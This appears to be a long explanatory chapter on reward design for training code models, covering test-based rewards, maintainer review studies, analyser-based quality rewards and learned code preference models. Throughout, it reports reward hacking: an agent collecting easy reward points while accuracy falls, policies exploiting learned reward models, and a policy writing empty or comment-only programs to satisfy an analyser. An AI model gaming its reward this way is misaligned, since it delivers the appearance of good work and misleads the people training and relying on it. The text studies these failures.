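A hand-written reward can also rise while quality falls or barely improves. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned separate points for searching, citing sources, using the right format and answering correctly. The agent learned to collect the easier points, and its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while its reward rose. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model answering questions about charts was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose to 4.7 times its original level, but its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its original level.

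In both cases, someone reading the reward function could have foreseen the problem. The bias toward longer responses in Singhal and colleagues' reward models wasn't written down anywhere and was discovered only from the responses. Correcting it requires new data and possibly more knowledgeable raters.

Training a policy on a test suite does not reward flattery or padding, but it does not reward clear names either. Test suites and learned rewards are both proxies, and a policy trained hard on either will tend to neglect or exploit whatever that proxy gets wrong. Because their weaknesses differ, a developer can use one to check the other, provided the tests measure what they are supposed to.

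## Automated tests as a reward for code, and what they miss

A test suite becomes a reward function once a program turns its results into a number. During training, the program runs the code from the policy's response on each test's input, compares the output with the right answer, and combines the results into a reward. Somebody has to write the tests and the rule for combining their results, so the reward is hand-written, like the backflip formula.

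Suppose a suite has m tests, and oₜ is 1 if the code passes test t and 0 if it fails. The two simplest rules are:

- all-or-nothing: R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ
- partial credit: R = (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₘ) / m

One test-based reward gives 1 to code that passes every test and 0 to all other code. Another is the share of tests the code passes. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early system for training language models with test-based rewards, used four levels: −1 for code that doesn't compile, −0.6 for code that crashes, −0.3 for code that runs but fails a test, and +1 for code that passes every test.

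The table applies the three rules to five attempts at `average_pass`, using the four tests from the introduction.

| Attempt | Tests passed | All-or-nothing | Partial credit | Scale of Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear version | 4 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Convoluted version | 4 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Clear version without the check for "nobody passed" | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| A function that always returns 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
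| Clear version with a missing bracket | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The third attempt is nearly right but divides by zero when nobody passes, and the fourth is useless. Partial credit gives both the same reward, while the four-level scale rewards the fourth more because it penalizes a wrong answer less than a crash. None of the rules gives the first two attempts different rewards.

Tests were still a big improvement on earlier rewards. Earlier systems for generating text had trained on word-overlap scores such as ROUGE, but Le and colleagues cite several studies in which such scores correlated very little with whether a program worked. Renaming every variable changes many of a program's words but none of its outputs, and changing a single `>=` to `>` can change the outputs.

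Le and colleagues also trained a second network to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and used it to estimate how much each token had contributed to that outcome. Their model, with 770 million parameters, solved just over 2% of the problems in a difficult benchmark on the first attempt, and just over 20% with a thousand attempts.

### DeepSeek-R1 and verifiable rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied such rewards to a much larger model. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, using only hand-written rules for the reward. The rules rewarded correct answers and putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. To check correctness, a program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran solutions to competition programming problems against a set of tests. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics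 competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The training algorithm makes the policy answer each question 16 times and grades every response against the others. If rᵢ is the reward of response i, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the reward is all-or-nothing and 4 of 16 programs pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 fail, no program is above or below average, and the policy learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all 16 pass, even if eight are clear and eight are convoluted.

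DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. It had observed that policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, which is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Retraining the reward model, the usual way to correct this, also takes a lot of compute and complicates training. A program that checks answers needs no retraining when the policy changes. DeepSeek claimed only that such a program is less susceptible to exploitation than a reward model, not that it is immune.

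R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed part of this with another written rule, which rewarded the share of words in the intended language. The rule made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. DeepSeek did use reward models for general requests. It trained the one for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs rated by an earlier DeepSeek model. DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

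That final stage improved how well the model's answers pleased a judge much more than it improved programming. Scores rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, which both test how well answers please a judge. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the score rose from 64.6 to 65.9. These results show that a model can be strong at verifiable tasks and still have much to gain on requests without a checkable answer. Earlier stages had already trained heavily on code and mathematics, so the small gain in programming doesn't prove that more training with automated tests couldn't have helped.

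### Partial credit on larger tasks

A coding agent fixing a fault in a large project often fails every attempt at a hard task, so an all-or-nothing reward gives it nothing to learn from. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *CodeLift* that partial credit, the obvious alternative, can make training collapse, which they attribute to the way it weights tests.

Some requirements have many more tests than others. If `average_pass` had twenty more tests on lists in which nobody passes, the function that always returns 0 would pass 22 of 24 tests and earn a reward of 0.92. The nearly finished function that crashes on such lists would earn 0.08.

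Most tests in a real project also pass before the agent changes anything, because they check features that already work. Suppose the reward is the fraction of tests that pass, and 95 of 100 already do, while the other five check a new feature. An agent that changes nothing earns 0.95. One that gets the new feature working but breaks six old tests earns 0.94, so the reward trains the agent to avoid risky changes more than to add features. And since most tests are easy, a change can earn a high reward while failing every difficult one.

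To address this, Xu and colleagues group tests that have the same pattern of passes and failures across attempts, and give more weight to the groups that more kinds of attempt fail. They also give credit for progress that the agent later undoes. The table shows how often a 30-billion-parameter model solved a task at the first attempt after training with different rewards. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified.

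| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (Python tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| All-or-nothing | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Partial credit, balanced between old and new tests | 34.5% | 16.9% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 38.3% | 20.2% |

Plain partial credit is missing from the table because training with it broke down early. The new method makes better use of the same tests, but it can't reward anything they don't check. When every attempt passes a test, that test's weight falls to zero, so two programs that pass every test still earn the same reward.

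### What a passing program can still get wrong

Some faults lie in behaviour that no test covers. The two versions of `average_pass` agree on every list of whole numbers, but spreadsheets often mark a missing score as NaN ("not a number"), and in Python every size comparison with NaN is false. The clear version keeps a score if it is at least 50, so it skips the missing score and returns 70 for the scores 60, 80 and NaN. The convoluted version keeps a score if it is *not below* 50, so it counts the missing score as a pass and returns NaN as the average. Another test would catch this, but only if somebody thought to write it. A policy trained hard on a fixed set of tests can also learn to pass them without doing the task.

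Tests also miss problems of *non-functional quality*, such as the tangled logic that made the convoluted version easy to break when the school changed its pass mark. Correct, readable code can still *not fit the project's conventions or intent*. Both versions have the number 50 written into them. If the school's software already keeps the pass mark in a central setting, a maintainer might well reject even the clear version, because the next person to change the setting would not know that this function ignores it.

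*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. An agent had to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning a program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen.

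Tests can also reject correct code. Both versions of `average_pass` return 50.0 for a single score of 50, so a test that compared the printed result with the text "50" would fail them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, found that some tests required details of the solution that the task description never mentioned, while others checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken in some way and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. An overly strict test makes a model look worse than it is on a benchmark, and would train the policy away from correct solutions if used as a reward.

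### How maintainers judged code that passed

METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, which suggests how much these omissions matter in practice. The study's 296 changes came from five models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and covered 95 tasks from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Four maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they ordinarily would, and METR did not tell them who had written each one. They either accepted the change or asked for revisions and gave the main reason.

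METR based the adjustment for strictness on 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore be at 50% of the human level. Changes that failed the tests counted as rejected. Acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test score with the adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

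METR (2026) found a gap in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so the difference may partly reflect that person's standards. METR also estimated the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact figures are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks cover only a narrow range of lengths.

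The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes included all the omissions described above. Some were functional faults, such as bugs and damage to other code, which better tests could in principle have caught. Others concerned quality, including wordiness and departures from the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted barely more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 did clearly worse than the Anthropic models.

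The review differed somewhat from normal code review. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, the problems were old, and some maintainers may have recognised the human solutions. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the remaining faults, so the study measures how far test scores overstate the usefulness of a first attempt rather than what the models can do.

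All five models are more than a year old. Lu and colleagues' benchmark, FrontierCode, has results for newer ones. It comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and listed the faults that would make them reject a solution. Any such fault results in a score of zero. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores can't be compared with METR's, because Cognition chose difficult tasks and low-scoring code may not have passed ordinary tests. They are also out of date, since Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

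Studies of agents' work in real projects show a similar but less dramatic pattern. Davis (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 changes by agents with 1,130 by people, all meant to make software more efficient and collected up to June 2026. Projects accepted 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the people's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 accepted changes by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), which covers 182 projects, found that agents' code needed more corrections and introduced more security weaknesses, but didn't need more maintenance of every kind. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents differed more from each other than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance.

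None of these comparisons is an experiment, because agents and people choose different tasks. A maintainer's acceptance is also only a proxy for good code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 study of 659,501 proposed changes, in which an author's history with the project and connections to its maintainers mattered more for acceptance than whether the change included tests.

### Building on code that passed

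If readability and sound design matter, code that lacks them should be harder for the next person or agent to change. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this with a method called CodeThread. They took benchmark tasks in which an agent has to fix a fault or add a feature, removed the code inside the functions each task concerns, and had an agent rewrite it. They kept only versions that passed all the tests of the original functions and had not already solved the task. The agent then attempted the task on both the agent-written version and the original developers' version.

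The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Agent | Verified, on human code | Verified, on agent code | Pro, on human code | Pro, on agent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 66.7% | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 61.6% | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| GLM 4.7 | 65.7% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.7% | 68.7% | 43.6% | 36.7% |

Two further benchmarks brought the total to 16 comparisons, and agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of them, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The clearest exception was a gain of 6.2 points for Claude, but that comparison had only 16 tasks, so a single task accounts for the difference. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the smaller gaps could be chance. The average loss was twice as large for reorganising existing code (8.2 points) as for fixing bugs (4.1 points), which makes sense if the structure of the code is part of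 the problem.

Patel and colleagues looked at the tasks where an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. They computed four standard measures for each starting version, including the number of independent paths and the number of lines, but differences in these measures did not help predict which version the agent would succeed on. A better predictor was whether the agent's version handled invalid input or errors differently from the human one, for example by returning an empty value where the original reported an error. When it did, the odds that the agent had succeeded only on the human version were 1.83 times as high. As with the difference over NaN, the current code's tests do not catch these differences, which cause trouble in later code.

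All the factors together explained only a small part of the pattern. A language model that reviewed the individual failures attributed about a fifth of them to changes in how the code handled input or errors. The original developers also wrote the tests for the second task with their own code in mind, so an agent's version might fail them because it reports a different error, not because it is harder to maintain. The study also did not include people, who may struggle with things that cause an agent no trouble.

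CodeThread does suggest one way to test maintainability, by running the tests after a second change to the code as well as after the first. Using this as a reward would take a lot of compute, because another agent would have to build on every program the policy writes. DeepSeek had already found that testing ordinary software engineering tasks was too slow for large-scale training.

### Writing down more of what reviewers want

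The strongest reply is that programs other than tests can also examine code. A *static analyser* reads code without running it and reports problems such as unused variables, missing explanations or passwords written into the program. Other tools measure complexity or time how long a program takes. Any of these can be part of a reward. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of language models for code, includes rewards for quality in its chapter on verifiable rewards.

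Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, tried it. They combined existing analysers with some of their own, covering maintainability, security, speed and reliability. Each problem found in a program adds a penalty between 0.5, for a remark, and 10, for a critical fault. If W is the sum of the penalties, the quality score is

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

and the reward for a response is

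0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

They trained three small models on 200 Python problems, with and without the quality score. A language model generated the problems, which were meant to bring out differences in quality.

| Model | Quality, without and with the score in the reward | Tests passed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) | 0.77 and 0.88 | 57% and 69% |
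| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.86 and 0.89 | 60% and 61% |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 0.79 and 0.86 | 31% and 22% |

A higher quality score is weak evidence of better code, because the models had been trained on that score. So the researchers showed people pairs of programs, one from each version of the Qwen model, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which was of higher quality. The participants chose the program from the model trained with the quality score in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. The analysers in this case rewarded something that people recognised as better code, so a formula can evidently capture a lot of what tests miss. They also take less than a second per program and need no raters during training.

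However, the result is for one small model, which also had the largest improvement in correctness. The formula can also score a program that fails half the tests above a correct one. A correct program with one remark from the analysers scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83, while a program that passes only half the tests but gets no remarks scores 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.85. This may have contributed to the fall in OLMo's correctness. Different weights would avoid this problem, but somebody still has to decide how much clean code should count relative to passing tests.

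An analyser of this kind would probably rate the clear `average_pass` above the convoluted one, which has no explanatory line and uses single-letter names. But a policy could satisfy it by adding an explanation and longer names to the convoluted version without untangling the logic. Patel and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because the standard measures of complexity and length did not identify the code that was harder to build on.

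Speed is easier to measure than readability, but a faster program may use more memory or be harder to follow. Davis found that about half of the efficiency changes whose authors reported checking them included no performance figures, and that authors rarely quantified the trade-offs. A reward that adds speed to other qualities needs numbers for those trade-offs.

Project conventions can also become rules. The FrontierCode benchmark runs each project's own style checks, limits which files an agent may change, and confirms that the tests an agent writes fail on the old, faulty code. A rule against splitting a warning between `LOG_WARNING` and the error output would be easy to write once someone had seen an agent do it. The maintainers who created the benchmark spent more than 40 hours on each task trying to foresee such problems. They still relied on a language model to judge the code's readability,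 design and adherence to the project's customs. Developers also try to learn these judgments from people's choices between programs.

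## Reward models trained on code preferences

Both versions of `average_pass` pass every test, but a reviewer would readily choose the clear one. A reward model could learn to score the clear version higher if it were trained on pairs of working programs that differ in the qualities reviewers care about. METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, so a reward model has much to learn beyond what the tests measure. These pairs are hard to get because comparing two programs takes longer than comparing two clips of a robot and requires people who can program. Most developers have therefore used labels that already exist or that a program can produce.

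### Where the pairs come from

The most direct source of code preferences is people's votes. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) had users compare two programs written for the same request. Another source is the history of software projects. When a project accepts a revision that makes a file easier to read, the new version can count as preferred and the old one as rejected. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) collected such pairs on a large scale.

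Tests can supply labels too. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, paired programs that pass every test with programs that fail at least one. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviews studies that used a static analyser or a language model to choose the better program. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also uses signals from people working with coding agents, though these are mostly remarks and actions rather than comparisons.

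The table shows what each kind of label would teach a reward model about the two versions of `average_pass`.

| Source of the label | What decides the winner | Result for `average_pass` |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | a user who has run both programs | the outputs are identical, so the clear version wins only if the user reads the code |
| Accepted revisions | a programmer's change, which the project kept | the clear version wins if somebody rewrote the convoluted one |
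| Tests | the test suite | no pair, because both versions pass |
| Analysers or other models | a set of rules or a model's judgement | the clear version probably wins, for its explanatory line and longer names |

Code preferences can come from votes, accepted revisions, test results or an analyser's verdicts, but only votes come from a person comparing two programs directly. An accepted revision shows that somebody thought the new version was worth having, but the reason has to be inferred. A reward model trained on test results learns to reproduce a hand-written reward, and one trained on an analyser's verdicts learns to reproduce the analyser's rules.

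### Votes from people who ran the programs

BigCodeArena is a website where a user types a request and two unnamed language models each write a program. The site runs both programs and shows the results together, because users might otherwise favour the faster model. Before voting, the user can click through a web page or play a game, and can also read and edit the code. In five months of 2025 the site collected about 14,000 conversations. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run.

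They used these votes to test 15 language models as judges. Each judge had to predict whether the user had preferred the first program, the second, or neither, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The judges did this once with the code alone and once with the results of running it, such as error logs and screenshots.

| Judge | Accuracy with code only | Accuracy with code and results |
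|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the judges became more accurate when they saw the results, while the two InternVL3 models became much less accurate. The gains were largest for tasks such as drawing diagrams, where a picture shows most of what matters. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 55.0% to 71.8% on diagrams, but only from 52.0% to 57.9% on algorithmic problems. Much stronger judges are now available, so the accuracy figures in the table are out of date.

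The voters had also seen the programs run, so a judge with screenshots has more of the information they used. It predicts their votes more accurately, but the votes may still be wrong. The main experiments did not compare people's votes with and without running the code, but Zhuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often misjudged whether a program was correct when they could only read it. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment also accepted many wrong programs.

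Running the programs helps people judge what they do, but not much about how readable the code is. Somebody choosing between two travel websites may never look at the code, and rating maintainability separately was optional. The votes are also few by the standards of reward modelling, and Zhuo and colleagues used them to evaluate judges, not to train a reward model.

### Mining revisions that projects accepted

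Accepted revisions are far more plentiful. Paul and colleagues wanted pairs for five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability (treated as one), and security. They built the pairs as follows:

1. They searched public records of GitHub, where many projects keep their code, for changes to a single file in openly licensed projects.
2. Language models suggested search terms for each criterion, such as "simplify" and "dead code" for readability. The changes that matched these terms served to train small classifiers, which then found more changes of the same kind.
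3. The researchers kept a change only if it was part of a contribution that an established project had accepted and nobody had reversed it. "Established" meant at least 15 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), five contributors and ten reported issues.
4. Several language models read the old and new code and rated, from 1 to 5, how far the change improved the criterion and whether it also did other things. The researchers dropped changes with several purposes or no clear one.
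5. A language model wrote a request that either version could plausibly answer, in the style of a course assignment or a search query, for example.

Each example then pairs the new version, as the preferred response to the request, with the old version, as the rejected one. If a programmer had rewritten the convoluted `average_pass` as the clear one with the commit message "simplify", the two versions could have been included in this dataset.

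The fourth step is important because programmers often make several changes in one revision. If a revision tidies the names and also fixes a bug, a reward model can't learn from that comparison which change made the new version better. But the step relies on language models, not reviewers, to classify which revisions improved readability. The project's acceptance of a revision shows only that its maintainers were willing to include it.

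The method produced 126,586 training pairs, just over a third of a total of about 354,000. Most of the others came from existing datasets or from language models:

- 77,153 pairs contrast a program that answers a search query with a near miss.
- In 54,969 pairs, a language model had put bugs into working code.
- Another 37,690 pairs are artificial security fixes.
- Tens of thousands come from programming contests, including many in which the preferred program is at least five times as efficient as the other.

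Old and new versions of a file usually share most of their text, which removes many irrelevant differences between the two responses. But Pukdee and colleagues warn about edited pairs of this kind.

### One model for five criteria

Giving code a single score for quality requires deciding how to weigh speed against readability. Paul and colleagues avoided this by naming the criterion in the prompt. About 65% of the training examples came with an instruction to judge one criterion, 20% with a list of all the criteria, and 15% with no instruction. The same network can therefore give a fast but hard-to-follow function a high score for speed and a low one for readability. In tests, training with these instructions raised the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy on readability from 82.1% to 86.1%.

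The reward models, also called Themis, start from Qwen3 language models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. They train first on about 110,000 general preference pairs, including 7,068 votes from the Chatbot Arena website, and then on the code pairs. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with two additions:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) − λ log p(preferred) + μ(r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

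In the second term, p(preferred) is the probability that the network, used as a language model, gives to the preferred program. This term continues to train the network to write good code while it learns to score code. The third term discourages large scores. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between scores, so without the third term the scores could drift far from zero, where they tend to be less reliable.

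Suppose the clear version scores 1.2 and the convoluted one 0.2. Their sum is 1.4, so the third term is 1.96μ. Subtracting 0.7 from both scores gives 0.5 and −0.5, which leaves the gap at 1 and reduces the third term to zero.

The formula printed in the paper gives this term the opposite sign, which would reward large sums. Adding 100 to both scores in the example would lower the loss by about 40,560μ without improving any prediction, and adding more would lower it further without limit. The sign is probably a misprint, because the researchers describe the term as a way to restrain the size of the rewards and report that larger values of μ "overly constrained reward variance" and reduced accuracy, as a penalty would.

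### How well Themis predicts preferences

Paul and colleagues also built a benchmark of 8,866 pairs in eight programming languages and used it to compare Themis with dozens of earlier reward models. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the preferred program higher. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Reward model (parameters) | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability and maintainability | Security |
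|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis (32 billion) | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |
| Athene (70 billion) | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion) | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| AceMath (72 billion) | 84.8 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 56.2 |
| AceCodeRM (32 billion) | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |

AceCodeRM, which learned from pairs labelled by tests, was no better than chance on memory, readability or security. Athene and Skywork-Reward-V2, two general-purpose reward models, did much better than AceCodeRM on readability.

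A further experiment supports the idea that models learn little about readability from correctness pairs. An 8-billion-parameter version of Themis trained only on correctness pairs scored 90.3% on correctness but only 62.3% on readability. A version trained only on readability pairs scored 71.1% on readability, well below the 86.1% of the version trained on all the pairs. Paul and colleagues conclude that training on one criterion helps with the others, though the readability-only version also had fewer pairs to learn from.

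The 87.6% readability figure needs closer inspection because most of the pairs behind it came from the same mining method as the training data. The researchers took the test pairs from different projects and a later period, so Themis had not seen them, but they used the same kinds of search terms, classifiers and language-model ratings to select both sets. The benchmark also contains 128 readability pairs from an older collection, NoFunEval, in which each preferred version fixes a maintainability problem reported by an analyser.

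| Reward model | 1,371 pairs from the same mining method | 128 pairs from NoFunEval |
|---|---|---|
| Themis (32 billion) | 90.2% | 59.4% |
| Athene (70 billion) | 77.5% | 53.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion) | 77.0% | 54.7% |

The 59.4% comes from only 128 pairs, so it is uncertain by about 8.5 points either way and barely distinguishable from guessing. The NoFunEval pairs may be harder or have less reliable labels, since no model in the comparison got more than 67.2% of them right. But Themis's lead over Athene also shrinks, from nearly 13 points on the mined pairs to between 5 and 6 points (seven pairs) on NoFunEval. Themis may have partly learned to recognise the kind of revision its pipeline selects.

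This problem seems specific to readability. Themis scored 96.0% on 173 security pairs from another source and 86.3% on 212 pairs that compare the speed of programs written by language models. But all the readability pairs contain code written by people, and the mined ones date from before February 2021. In reinforcement learning, a reward model has to judge whatever the policy writes, but the benchmark doesn't test how well Themis judges the readability of AI-written code.

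Paul and colleagues tested Themis on AI-written solutions to contest problems, but only for correctness. They also tested the models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that contain tricks meant to fool a judge. The largest Themis model chose the correct program in 81–83% of these pairs, depending on the language, while Athene was close to chance at 52–54%. Resistance to such tricks would be useful in training, but the researchers did not train a policy against their reward models.

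### A learned copy of the tests

Zhu and colleagues used their reward model, CodeScaler, for training. To collect data for it, they first trained a policy in the ordinary way, with tests as the reward, on 24,000 programming problems, and kept the solutions it wrote along the way, including bad early attempts and good later ones. Solutions that passed every test became the preferred responses, and those that failed any test became the rejected ones. They also used correct solutions to other problems as rejected responses, so that the reward model would learn to check whether a program does what the request asks.

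A reward model can give a high score to code that looks plausible but doesn't even run, so Zhu and colleagues added a hand-written check. If a program breaks the rules of the programming language, its reward is 0. Otherwise, the reward is

ln(1 + exp(z))

where z is the reward model's score. This is always positive, so even a program with a score of −3 gets 0.05, slightly more than one that isn't valid code.

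They then trained new policies with different rewards on the same problems. The table shows the average percentage of solutions that passed the tests on four programming benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Policy with 8 billion parameters | Policy with 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.2 | 38.2 |
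| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.3 | 35.1 |

CodeScaler was trained to imitate tests but can be a better reward than the tests themselves, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its finer distinctions. When every attempt at a problem fails, an all-or-nothing test reward gives the policy nothing to learn from. CodeScaler can still score a nearly correct attempt above a hopeless one, even though its training labels only distinguished passing from failing.

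Learned rewards also work on problems that have no tests. When the researchers added 20,000 such problems, written by a language model, the smaller policy's average rose to 39.6%. In the same setting, training with Skywork-Reward-V2 collapsed, with responses growing steadily longer. Skywork-Reward-V2 had done far better than AceCodeRM on most of Paul and colleagues' criteria, yet it was the worst reward in both columns of the table. Accuracy on pairs was again a poor guide to usefulness in training.

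CodeScaler shows that a learned reward can match or beat tests at rewarding correct code. Its reward model doesn't help choose between the two versions of `average_pass`, because no pair in its data contains two correct solutions to the same problem. The model will still give the two versions different scores, and training will favour whichever scores higher. The difference reflects whatever features happened to accompany passing solutions in the data, which might include clear structure or might just be length.

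On Paul and colleagues' readability pairs, the 8-billion-parameter CodeScaler scored 73.5%, slightly below Skywork-Reward-V2 at the same size, so learning from tests does not seem to have made it better at judging readability. Zhu and colleagues measured only whether the policies' programs passed tests. Those results cannot replace a measure of quality, because *PreMaQ* (2026) found that neither a model's size nor its functional correctness identified which of four models wrote the most maintainable code.

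### Does training on these models improve code?

To answer this, researchers could train one policy on tests alone and another on tests plus a readability score from a model like Themis, then have programmers compare the resulting programs without knowing which policy wrote each one. No such experiment appears to have been published. Kadam's review of 628 studies on improving the quality of AI-written code, published between July 2021 and October 2026, found that reward models had received little study for any aspect of quality it considered.

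The review has a single author, a language model did the initial screening and data extraction under that author's supervision, and 687 potentially relevant reports were unavailable. The review could therefore have missed a relevant experiment, and companies may have run some without publishing them. But the gap fits a wider pattern, since only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they set out to improve.

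Researchers can measure readability independently. *Back to the Future* (2026) combines five public collections of human ratings with one of its own, covering 1,100 pieces of code in three languages. It also tests whether a model's score falls when code is deliberately made less readable. Researchers could use such data to choose an automatic measure that is not part of the training reward.

An untested language-model judge would be a riskier choice. Kadam cites a study in which a judge's readability scores for Python code had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.02). The scores from Kadam's own judge had a correlation of 0.72 with the average rating of two people, but the two were Kadam and a colleague.

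In the closest existing experiment, by Robeyns and Aitchison, people usually preferred the programs of a model trained with a hand-written quality score. So the best evidence that training can produce code people find better comes from a hand-written reward, the kind that preference models were supposed to improve on.

Evidence on pairs labelled by analysers is less encouraging. Kadam fine-tuned two Gemma models in several ways, including with DPO on pairs of programs that both passed the tests, where the preferred program had fewer analyser warnings. As a baseline, Kadam had the original models write several programs and kept the one with the fewest warnings, weighted by severity. Fine-tuning beat this baseline only on the number of warnings. It had no clear advantage in measured complexity, a language-model judge's ratings or security tests, so the models had mainly learned to satisfy the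 analyser.

In another study that Kadam cites, human reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had satisfied an analyser. Labels from a language model have a similar problem when the same model also evaluates the result. Kadam gives the example of CodeUltraFeedback, a dataset for which GPT-3.5 both labelled the code preferences and judged the models trained on them.

The clearest failures occurred when the reward measured quality alone. Kadam describes a policy that learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, because these have no faults for an analyser to find. By one standard formula, an empty program has a maintainability of 100%. A learned reward might not prevent this. Paul and colleagues removed trivial programs from their training data, so Themis had few examples from which to learn that an empty function is a bad answer to a request, and its score for one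 would be unreliable.

Rewarding one quality is not enough by itself, even when a computer can measure that quality accurately. *RLPF* (2026) trained policies to write fast programs and compared rewards based on correctness, measured running time, and both. Training on correctness alone produced working programs 50.0% of the time, but more than a third of these were no faster than a reference solution. Training on running time alone produced working programs only 37.9% of the time, though fewer of these were slow. With both in the reward, about half of the programs worked, and roughly 85% of those beat the reference. In Kadam's review, the reinforcement learning methods that avoided trivial code also combined a reward for quality with one for correctness.

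## Rubrics and rewards that combine tests with judgement

A computer can time a program, but it takes judgement to tell whether the program is well designed. One way to bring judgement into a reward is a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for a good response. People or a language model write the list, and another language model, the judge, decides whether a response meets each criterion. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

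r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight.

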